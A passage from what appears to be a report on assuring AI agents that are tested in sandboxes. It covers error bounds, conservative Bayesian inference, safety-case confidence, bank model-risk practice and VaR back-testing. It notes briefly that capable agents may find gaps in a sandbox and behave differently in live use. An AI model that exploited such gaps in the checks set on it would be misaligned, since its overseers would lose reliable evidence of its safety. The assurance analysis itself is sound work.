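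With ε at 0.001 and 200 steps, the difference can be as large as 20 percentage points, so an agent that never does harm in such a sandbox could do harm in up to a fifth of its real tasks. This bound is closely related to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's simulation lemma (2002), which limits how far an agent's expected reward in an approximate model of its environment can be from its expected reward in the real one.

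The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every mismatch leads to harm and that nothing later repairs it. This assumption is sometimes nearly true. If the coding agent makes a payment request at each of 200 steps and bills a customer twice after every false failure, about 18 per cent of its tasks will include a double billing. If it checks the account before retrying and so avoids 99 of every 100 double billings, the figure falls to about 0.2 per cent, even though ε is the same.

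For long tasks, the bound requires more accuracy than anyone is likely to demonstrate. To keep the difference below 0.1 percentage points over 200 steps, ε can be no more than five in a million. Even in the simplest case, where each sandbox response either matches the live one or doesn't, the company would need about 600,000 consecutive matches to be 95 per cent confident of that. The limit on ε also has to hold in every situation the agent might reach, including strange ones that ordinary traffic never produces. The bound is more useful for a five-step task, where an ε of 0.001 allows a difference of only half a percentage point. For longer tasks, the company would do better to compare final outcomes directly.

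### Where an estimate could come from

One way to estimate the chance that the model is wrong is to look at how often similar arguments have been wrong. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract medical papers. About six in 100,000 are retracted, but one statistical analysis suggests that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

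High stakes don't prevent such errors. In 1954, American scientists tested a nuclear device, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model omitted the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, shows why the formula needs both guesses. The analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning and put the chance of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the reported risk. Two researchers found a flaw after the accelerator had run for five years, but correcting it made the estimated risk even lower. The chance of an error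 therefore needs to be estimated separately from the harm it would cause, and a record of past errors mostly helps with the first estimate.

For sandboxes, the most relevant record is of false clearances. The false clearance risk that Zhan and colleagues measured for smart lamps includes every pass that fails in reality, whatever the cause. A company with a reliable estimate of this risk for data loss wouldn't need the formula, but it is more likely to have only a short history of releases. If one of its last 20 sandbox clearances failed because the sandbox lacked something, 5 per cent is a natural estimate, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. Those clearances may also have been for less capable agents, which were less likely to find the sandbox's gaps.

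Expert judgement can fill in where records are thin, but the result depends on what the experts are asked. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety function from a nuclear case study would fail when needed. Three of them doubted the system and gave very high failure rates. The group was about 90 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 100, yet the average rate implied by its judgements was one in 100, because even a small chance of a very high failure rate can raise the average that much. Engineers who are asked how confident they are in a sandbox therefore also need to say how bad things could be if they are wrong.

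Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the experts with AI systems in a structured group exercise. The systems estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters to a cybersecurity safety case was true. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent. Repeated runs gave similar results, so the method is reproducible, but a panel of AI systems can make the same mistake every time. The better evidence for the method is that it was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus, though only on a subset of questions that the researchers had selected.

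### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, avoids some of the guessing. In ordinary Bayesian analysis, an expert starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with test results. Few experts can justify a prior that detailed. In the conservative version, the expert states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give.

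Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through a simple case. An expert has confidence 1 − *x* that a system's failure rate is below *y*, and won't say more. The worst prior consistent with this puts a probability of 1 − *x* on a failure rate of exactly *y*, and the remaining *x* on a system that always fails. The chance of failure the next time the system is used is then at most:

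(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is the formula from Ord and colleagues with P(harm | model wrong) set to 1. For the coding agent, *x* is the 5 per cent chance that the sandbox is wrong. If the 0.1 per cent bound is certain to hold when the sandbox is right, the result is about 5.1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent before. The earlier figure was lower only because the engineers guessed that a wrong sandbox would lead to harm in just 2 per cent of runs.

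Bishop and colleagues admit that the bound is too pessimistic to be useful on its own. To claim a failure rate of one in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. But a system that always fails would fail on its first real use, so successful operation quickly rules out the worst possibilities. In one of their examples, the bound falls from 1.05 per cent to 0.057 per cent after 50 uses without failure.

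For the coding agent, the same method lowers the bound from 5.1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent after 100 clean runs on the live system. Sandbox runs can't achieve this, because the method requires test conditions that match real use and checks that catch every failure. But if the sandbox is wrong and the 2 per cent guess is correct, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 live runs will do harm. The company would have to supervise the runs closely and keep every action reversible, without changing the agent's work so much that the runs no longer represented real use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a related proposal for self-driving cars, in which a developer expands deployment in stages as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

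A worst-case prior is conservative only relative to a particular question. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress this in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, because the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question can produce an optimistic answer. A company that had bounded the chance of harm in the next run would need a new calculation for the chance of a whole year without harm.

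The worst case also covers only what the analyst has allowed to vary. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The coding agent's 3,000 runs might be 300 tasks repeated ten times each. If repeats of a task always give the same result, the company has only 300 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent.

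Missing detail in the records can cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. If the records show that it made a mistake but not which kind, even a deliberately cautious analysis can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The coding agent's logs would have this problem if they recorded "task failed" for both a crash and a deleted table.

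### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody measured the 5 per cent or the 2 per cent in the coding example, and putting them into a formula can make them look like measurements. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) cites the Challenger space shuttle disaster as a warning. Engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. Verbal estimates can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently.

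Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case and found implausible results in many of them. In one example, they cut confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. An environment model that omits part of the real surroundings is much like an incomplete list of hazards, so a method with this fault would hide how much doubt about the model should lower confidence in safety. The total-probability formula doesn't have this fault, because its result approaches P(harm | model wrong) as the chance that the model is wrong approaches 100 per cent.

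The main reply to the objection is that leaving out P(model wrong) amounts to setting it to zero. Anyone who takes the 0.1 per cent sandbox bound as the agent's real risk has done this, and no engineer would defend that value. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public decisions about risk, argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

This is a good argument against zero, but it doesn't show that 5 per cent is a better guess than 1 or 20. A company can deal with that by trying a range of guesses. With a sandbox bound of 0.1 per cent, the total risk per run comes out as follows:

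| Chance that the sandbox is wrong | Harm in 0.5% of runs if wrong | Harm in 2% of runs if wrong | Harm in 10% of runs if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 20% | 0.18% | 0.48% | 2.08% |

The totals differ by a factor of 20, so quoting only one would be misleading, but the company may not need a precise figure to decide. If it can tolerate harm in 3 per cent of runs, the agent passes under every combination, and if it can tolerate only 0.05 per cent, the agent fails under every combination. If the limit is 0.3 per cent, the decision depends on the guesses, and the company should find better evidence about the sandbox before deploying the agent.

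Ord and colleagues used their formula similarly for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, to work out what someone would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. With an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety report was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low. Working backwards like this shows which belief needs support, but it doesn't produce a probability of disaster.

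### Resolving doubts one at a time

In Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, Assurance 2.0, assessors estimate probabilities last. They first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters and either resolve each one or accept it as a negligible risk. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

For the coding agent, one defeater is that some job outside the sandbox may read a table the agent deletes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) would call this an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. Unlike a 5 per cent chance of error, this defeater is specific enough for the engineers to investigate. They can search the live database's logs for everything that reads the table and add what they find to the sandbox.

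Some practical evidence supports this approach. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to review DeepMind's safety case, and they report that it let them find important problems. As part of the review, they tried a formal method of weighing the evidence. Using it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful".

Combining many small probabilities is also harder than it looks from the two-part formula. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied two methods from an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to part of a cybersecurity safety case with seven uncertain components. One method multiplies together the confidence levels for the components, and the other adds up the doubts. Both require about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component to reach 95 per cent confidence overall. A thorough safety case has more components, so it would tend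 to score worse than a careless one.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims support each other, and this choice can matter more than the confidence in each claim. In their example, three claims have confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent. The combined confidence is 55 per cent if all three must hold and nothing is known about how they are related. If each claim independently supports the same conclusion, it is 99.7 per cent. The second figure holds only if the claims share no weakness, and three tests in the same sandbox are all missing whatever the sandbox leaves out.

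Multiplication is still correct for the example from Barrett, Fox and colleagues, where the claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack, then update the safety case, then take the AI system offline, all within seven days. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that all three succeed is a product, which is only about 20 per cent at the paper's illustrative confidence levels. The low figure at least partly reflects a real weakness in the safety claim, which rests on a chain of uncertain steps.

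The main weakness of listing defeaters is that the list leaves out any that nobody thought of. Some assessors count resolved defeaters, a measure that *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes as "Baconian probability". A safety case with 18 of its 20 known defeaters resolved scores 18|20. One whose writers thought of only three and resolved them all scores 3|3, which looks better but may reflect a less thorough search. The count also gives a trivial doubt about wording the same weight as a doubt about whether the sandbox is sealed.

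Environment-model error is especially hard to fit into such a list. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors set aside remaining doubts once they have shown that these pose negligible risk. They can do this for a known simplification, such as a dummy email server, but not for an omission that nobody has noticed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a separate category, "contextual doubt", for uncertainty about surroundings that the developer doesn't control. They suggest managing it by monitoring the system in operation, but acknowledge that monitoring may miss kinds of problem that nobody has seen before.

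The company could resolve every defeater its engineers can find, and then use P(model wrong) only for omissions they may have missed, where a number is most useful. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong, using the same formula as Ord and colleagues. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases don't estimate the likelihood of harm, and that developers should build separate risk models for that.

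There is no settled rule for how far engineers should lower that probability as they resolve defeaters. Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether resolving one should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. The answer probably depends on what the search finds. If the engineers search the logs thoroughly and find one missing job, they can add it to the sandbox and reasonably lower their estimate. Finding six would show them that their picture of the live system was poor, so even after adding all six they should expect the sandbox to lack other things that don't appear in the logs.

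## How do banks handle the possibility that a model is wrong?

In this section, a "model" is a bank's calculation, not an AI system. Large banks run hundreds of models. They keep an inventory of them, examine the important ones closely, compare predictions with results, restrict how staff use them, and hold extra capital in case these steps miss an error. They seldom estimate the chance that any one model is wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes most of these steps in general terms. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, has set exact numbers for some of these steps for models of trading losses.

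Those models estimate value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a bank's trading should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If the one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. A common kind of VaR model calculates what the bank's current holdings would have gained or lost on each day of the past year or so. It uses the recent past to represent the market, much as OpenAI's forecasts used conversations with the previous system.

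Suppose a hypothetical bank owns a group of corporate bonds and, to offset the risk, has bet that a similar group will fall in price. Either position alone would have a VaR of $10 million. In the bank's data the two groups of bonds have moved closely together, with a correlation of 0.95, so a loss on one position usually comes with a gain on the other. If price changes follow a normal distribution, the VaR of the two positions together is:

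√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.95 × 10 × 10) = √10 ≈ $3.2 million

Most of the bank's apparent safety comes from that 0.95.

### From the inventory to the assumptions

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, with enough information for managers to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. The combined risk can be greater than it appears from the individual entries. If the bank's VaR model and its model for lending to bond dealers both assume that the two groups of bonds move together, both models will be wrong on the day the bonds don't. SR 26-2 lists shared assumptions, data and methods among the sources of this aggregate risk, as the 2011 guidance did. In a safety case, this would be a common-mode failure.

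Managers then rate the model's materiality and inherent risk. Under SR 26-2, materiality depends on the model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much its output affects the bank's decisions. Inherent risk depends on factors such as the model's complexity, assumptions and data quality. The bond model is highly material because it helps set the bank's capital. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than keep it on the list and watch for signs that it has become material.

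Banks normally validate a model before first using it, starting with its conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and may compare it with an alternative model. For the bond model, they would ask which years the 0.95 came from and whether it held in earlier crises. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of experience in managing model risk, recommends starting from what the model is for and what could go wrong, then defining a measure and an acceptable limit for each possible failure.

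Some errors are mundane. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) gives the examples of an overseas office whose positions are reported incorrectly and a computer that divides by 250 when it should divide by 225. Other errors are omissions, such as leaving out a variable for the difference in yield between two kinds of bond.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a test for omissions at every trading desk that wants to use its own model for capital. Each day, the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss twice on the same holdings, once with the risk model's simplified pricing and once with the full pricing behind its reported results. It compares the two series over 250 days in two ways:

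- The rank correlation measures whether good and bad days come in the same order in both series. It has to be above 0.80 for a clear pass, and below 0.70 the desk fails.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It has to be below 0.09 for a clear pass, and above 0.12 the desk fails.

The desk has to pass on both correlation and distance because a model that captured exactly half of every gain and loss would still have a perfect rank correlation. If daily results follow a normal distribution, that model's distance would be about 0.16, so the desk would fail. Oefinger and colleagues' proposal for learned simulators requires only a correlation, so it would not detect this kind of error. But the Basel test can't detect a missing variable that hardly moves during the 250 days, because the two calculations will agree until the variable moves.

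### Counting the bad days

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. For VaR, banks usually do this by back-testing. The bank counts exceptions, which are days when it lost more than the model's figure, over the past 250 days. An accurate 99 per cent model should produce two or three exceptions.

The bank counts exceptions twice, once using the actual trading result and once using a hypothetical result that revalues yesterday's closing positions at today's prices. The hypothetical result prevents a change in the bank's holdings from looking like an error in the model. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations for a similar reason. Only the higher count matters. A day with a missing figure also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. This rule is stricter than Zhan and colleagues' false clearance risk, which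 leaves out trials without a clear verdict.

The number of exceptions determines a multiplier, which the bank applies to its measured risk to calculate its capital. With zero to four exceptions, the model is in the green zone and the multiplier is 1.50. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, which the 1996 version called yellow, and the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. With ten or more, the model is in the red zone, and either the multiplier becomes 2.00 or the supervisor forbids the bank to use the model.

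The test often misses a bad model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each number of exceptions for models of different accuracy, assuming that the days are independent. Adding those probabilities up by zone gives:

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
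| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the stated exception rate falls in the green zone about 44 per cent of the time and almost never in the red zone. A stricter threshold would catch more bad models but penalise more good ones. If a single exception were enough for rejection, the test would reject 92 per cent of accurate models. The Committee concluded that no single threshold works, so it has an amber zone, where the result is a reason to ask questions.

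More data would help. With 1,000 days of data and a green zone set by the same rule, the model with double the stated rate would fall in the green zone only about 10 per cent of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and the market and the bank's holdings will have changed over that time, so the oldest results are weak evidence of the model's current accuracy.

The test also doesn't account for the size of the losses. A loss of $3.3 million and a loss of $30 million each count as one exception when the VaR is $3.2 million. The Committee tells supervisors to take size into account, but the multiplier depends only on the number of exceptions.

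A bank in the amber zone has to show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiplier. Under the 1996 framework, it should explain every exception and sort the explanations into groups. Errors in the basic calculation are the most serious, while some imprecision is normal. Other exceptions come from bad luck, market moves the model didn't predict, or trades made during the day. The bank can also back-test each desk separately to find the source of a problem.

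The framework allows leniency in rare cases when the whole market changes suddenly. Ten exceptions in a month may then all have the same cause, so a supervisor may tell the bank to update its model quickly instead of raising the multiplier. This avoids penalizing the bank ten times for one error, but it also spares the bank a higher multiplier when its model is least reliable.

Monitoring covers changes that the count may be slow to reflect, such as new products, different clients or a shift in the market. Another chapter of the Basel Committee's rules lets a supervisor require a bank to base its model on a shorter, more recent period of data when prices become much more volatile, but no shorter than six months. The model then adapts faster but has fewer bad days to learn from, with only about three trading days in the worst 2.5 per cent of a six-month period.

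### Limits, margins and overlays

When the checks reveal a weakness, or can't rule one out, the bank can limit how it uses the model. SR 26-2 recommends extra analysis before anyone uses a model for a new purpose. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Under the Basel rules, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level must calculate capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. The desk can return to its own model only after it has kept its results within the limits for a full year and passed the test for omissions.

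The multiplier is a margin, an allowance that covers known or suspected model error, and it applies even to a model in the green zone. The minimum multiplier was 3 in 1996. It is now 1.5, but banks apply it to a measure based on a period of market stress.

Gerhard Stahl, a statistician who worked for the German bank supervisor, gave a mathematical argument for the original 3 in 1997. Let σ be the standard deviation of daily results. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 99 per cent VaR is 2.33σ. If the bank knows only that the distribution is symmetric around zero and has standard deviation σ, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the chance of a loss larger than *k*σ is at most 1/(2*k*²). Setting this to 1 per cent gives *k* ≈ 7.07, so the true VaR could be as high as 7.07σ, about three times the normal figure. Multiplying by 3 therefore covers almost any error in the shape of the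 distribution.

Like conservative Bayesian inference, the argument assumes the worst about everything except a few fixed facts. One of those facts is σ, which a model can also get wrong. If the bond bank's correlation falls, its true σ may be three times the estimate. Correcting for that error would use up the whole multiplier, which wasn't designed to cover it.

The increases for exceptions are meant only to restore the model's intended coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98 per cent of days when it should cover 99. For a normal distribution, the loss at the 99 per cent level is about 1.14 times the loss at 98 per cent, so raising the multiplier by 13 per cent, from 1.50 to 1.70, roughly corrects the shortfall. Real trading results have more extreme losses than a normal distribution, and the Committee says it took this into account when choosing the increases.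 Even so, the largest increase is only a third.

An overlay is an adjustment that staff make to a model's output because they know or suspect that the output is wrong. If the reviewers distrust the 0.95, the bank might add $2 million to the VaR of $3.2 million until someone improves the model. Staff can apply an overlay quickly, and it can cover a problem they don't yet have the data to measure. It is also easy to leave in place for years, or to set at whatever level the business finds convenient. UK supervisors therefore expect banks to document these adjustments, review them regularly and plan to fix the underlying weakness.

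### Errors that the data can't reveal

A correlation of 0.95 may fit every day in the bank's records and still be wrong in the next crisis. Back-testing on those records can't reveal this error, just as more sandbox runs can't reveal the missing invoicing job. Banks have several ways to deal with such errors, none of which requires estimating how likely the error is.

The simplest method is a sensitivity test, in which the bank changes an assumption and recalculates. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 raises the VaR of the two bond positions from $3.2 million to $10 million. With no correlation, it is about $14 million. The risk of each group of bonds is the same in all these calculations, so the whole increase comes from the correlation assumption. If the bank can tolerate a loss of only $5 million at a correlation of 0.5, it can halve both positions. Setting this limit on use doesn't require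 the bank to guess how likely a correlation that low is.

A stress scenario changes many things at once and often describes an event that has never happened. For example, an older chapter of the Basel Committee (2020) rules includes tests for portfolios that depend on whether groups of companies default together. The bank must calculate its loss if the three companies whose defaults would hurt it most all default and it recovers nothing, then repeat the calculation with four companies. Managers can compare these losses with the bank's capital, though the test does not estimate how likely the defaults are.

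For complex assets that rarely trade, the value in a bank's accounts may itself come from a model. European Union rules require a reserve in case that model is wrong. The bank values the asset with several plausible models or settings and uses the results to find a cautious value that it is 90 per cent confident it could get in a sale. If the accounts value the asset at $100 million and the cautious value is $96 million, the bank deducts $4 million from its capital. The reserve depends on which alternatives the bank tries, so it does not protect against an error that all of them share.

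Regulators also require separate capital for risks that a model leaves out. Under the Basel rules, a variable with too few real market prices behind it is "non-modellable". The bank can't include it in its main capital calculation, so it holds separate capital against the loss estimated in a stress scenario. If the variable later causes an exception in the back-test, the bank may ask the supervisor to disregard the exception, but only if the separate capital is larger than the whole loss. In the Basel Committee's example, a desk with a VaR of €1 million loses €1.5 million and has separate capital of €0.8 million. That capital would cover the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeded VaR, but the exception still counts because the capital is less than the whole loss.

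### What happened in 2007 and 2008

VaR models did badly in the financial crisis. UBS, a large Swiss bank, went past the red-zone threshold of ten exceptions in both 2007 and 2008, with dozens in 2008. In its 2008 annual filing, UBS reported a loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs, mainly from trading in bonds and related assets. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń, economists at the Federal Reserve, later found that VaR figures at several large banks had been too cautious before the crisis, and that exceptions during it were far too frequent and came in clusters.

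The switch from too cautious to not cautious enough shows why years of back-tests with almost no exceptions didn't establish that the models were good. A model can be too cautious in a calm market and still adapt too slowly when the market changes, and results from the calm years can't distinguish that model from a good one.

The back-test detected the failure, but slowly. If a model's true exception rate suddenly rises from 1 to 10 per cent, five new exceptions take an average of 50 trading days to appear. By then the bank may have lost a great deal, and a larger multiplier requires it to find more capital just when capital is hardest to raise.

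No multiplier could correct UBS's worst problem, because the bank's model counted the risk as zero. UBS owned large amounts of the supposedly safest slices of packaged American mortgage debt. According to its report to shareholders in April 2008, it had bought protection on many of these positions against only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses, because past prices suggested that this would be enough. Its risk systems treated the positions as fully hedged, so the positions added nothing to VaR. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the supervisor's report on the losses, also found failures in how the bank had assessed these risks.

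Some of the hedges also failed. UBS had bought protection from specialist insurers, which got into trouble when the mortgage debt they insured collapsed. By the end of March 2009, the protection should have been worth $12.4 billion to the bank, but UBS (2009) had written off $7.8 billion of that because the insurers might not pay. A model that assumed the insurers would pay whatever happened to the mortgage market was wrong about the situation in which the bank needed them. In the same report, UBS said it used stress scenarios and judgement to identify dangerous concentrations of risk, but warned that it could still lose money elsewhere if markets moved together in ways it had not anticipated.

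Regulators made their first changes in 2009, when the Basel Committee told banks to calculate a second, "stressed" VaR, which applies price movements from a past crisis to current holdings. It also told them to hold capital for defaults and credit downgrades that ordinary VaR missed. In the US version of the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), the number of exceptions sets the multiplier for both ordinary and stressed VaR. Stressed VaR prevents a few calm years from making a bank look safe. It helps less with a new kind of crisis, because the price movements come from a past one.

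Later the Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital. It also added the test for omitted variables and the separate capital for non-modellable ones. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, here the worst 2.5 per cent. For a normal distribution it is 2.34σ, almost the same as the 99 per cent VaR. It is larger when extreme losses are more common, since a $30 million loss raises the average much more than a $3.3 million loss.

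Back-testing still uses VaR because counting exceptions is much simpler than checking an average of rare losses. A bank can therefore pass the back-test with a model that predicts how often large losses occur but badly underestimates their size, even though the bank's capital has to cover the full losses.

### The rules in 2026

The Basel rules on back-testing apply only to trading models. In April 2011, US regulators issued broader guidance, SR 11-7, on every model a bank uses. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, a shorter text from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

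The new guidance keeps the main ideas of the old one, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the regulators removed detailed passages on VaR back-testing, early-warning measures and checks of computer code, and put less emphasis on separating validators from developers. This change doesn't abolish back-testing for capital, which comes from separate rules.

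The regulators also loosened the guidance in other ways. They expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion in the old guidance. They state that the new version sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

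The argument for the change is that rigid rules waste effort. A small bank that revalidates a minor model every year to satisfy an examiner has less time for a model whose failure could ruin it, and SR 26-2 tells banks to concentrate on material models. The risk is that banks may follow a voluntary standard least closely when business is good, which is when they most need someone to question a model that appears to be working. The guidance is too recent for its effects to be clear.

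Other supervisors have kept firmer expectations:

| Place | Main text | Who it covers | How binding it is | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2, from April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Leaves out generative and agentic AI |
| United Kingdom | SS1/23, from May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital | A supervisory expectation, with a named senior manager responsible | Included |
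| Canada | Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | A supervisory expectation | Included explicitly |
| Euro area | EU capital rules and the European Central Bank's guide to internal models | Banks that use their own models for capital | The capital rules are law, and the guide explains how the central bank applies them | The guide covers machine learning |

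The UK text comes closest to covering the full cycle described here. Its five principles cover identifying and rating models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the remaining risk, such as overlays and limits. Canada's guideline covers the widest range of institutions other than banks. The euro-area rules are the strictest about permission to use models, but they concentrate on models that determine capital and cover a bank's other models less.

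In a footnote, US regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from their guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to work out suitable controls under their general risk management. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin, issued the same day, the regulators said they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI in general, following an executive order.) The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the possible consequences of an agent's failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can make payments could be more dangerous than a sophisticated system that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). SR 26-2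 would not treat that payment agent as a model, because its definition excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that the framework creates no new requirements. The framework suggests that a bank might record what an agent may do, which systems it can reach and when a person has to step in, and that monitoring should look for rare, harmful events as well as average performance. It treats the principles of model risk management as possibly instructive for agents and adapts them to systems that change often and can give different answers to the same input.

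A bank that tested its payment agent in a copy of its own systems would rely on that copy to predict what the agent will do with real money. Under SR 26-2, the copy would probably not count as a model, since it is ordinary software with no financial theory in it. The guidance would therefore give the bank no specific reason to put the copy in its inventory, rate its importance or compare it with the live system.

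## Does a second, rival environment model reveal the errors of the first?

If that bank distrusted its copy, it could build a second one and check whether the agent passed in both. Banks already do this with their financial models. They build a challenger model for the same purpose as the main one and use disagreements between the two to find errors. A disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but models that agree may share a mistake. When researchers tried a second simulator on smart-home tasks, it detected none of the failures that the first had missed.

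### How banks compare models

Developers sometimes keep the second-best model from the design stage as the challenger. Otherwise, the validators build one or the bank buys one. Staff then run both models on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which bankers call benchmarking. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend comparing a model with simpler ones, more complex ones and industry standards, mainly to find out whether extra complexity is justified. A bank can answer that question with models fitted to the same data, but then any gaps in the data affect all of them.

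US guidance doesn't say how far a model and its benchmark must disagree before a bank acts. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 mentions benchmarking as one way to assess a model's soundness and leaves performance thresholds to each bank. The 2011 guidance was more explicit, telling banks to investigate discrepancies but warning that the benchmark might be the model in error and that a close match could be falsely reassuring.

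The bank with the two groups of bonds shows how that could happen. Suppose a second team recalculates its value-at-risk with different software but the same year of prices. The team will get about $3.2 million again, because the correlation in those prices is 0.95. If it instead uses prices from a past crisis in which the correlation was 0.5, it will get $10 million. Recalculating with the same prices could expose a programming mistake, but only the crisis prices could expose the bad assumption about the correlation.

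Supervisors can compare many banks at once. In an exercise the Basel Committee published in 2013, large international banks ran the same hypothetical trading positions through their own models. The implied capital ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the spread arose because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks, but much of it came from the banks' modelling choices. The models therefore could not all be right, but the comparison did not reveal which ones were wrong.

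EU law now requires a comparison like this every year. If a bank's results "diverge significantly" from those of its peers, its supervisor must find out why, and must intervene if the bank's method clearly understates the capital it needs. The directive also requires that these interventions not cause herd behaviour. If a bank adjusts its model only to get closer to the average, the model may still be wrong, and the next year's comparison will be less informative.

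### Why the models have to fail in different places

Suppose two simulators each miss 10 per cent of the hazards in an agent's real surroundings. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), so using both is ten times better than using one. But some of the misses may have a shared cause, such as an omission in the documents that both teams worked from. Let *p* be the share of hazards that each simulator misses, and β the fraction of those misses that come from the shared cause. Both simulators then miss approximately:

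β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. With *p* at 10 per cent, it gives:

| Share of each simulator's misses from the shared cause | Hazards both miss | Hazards only one catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18% |
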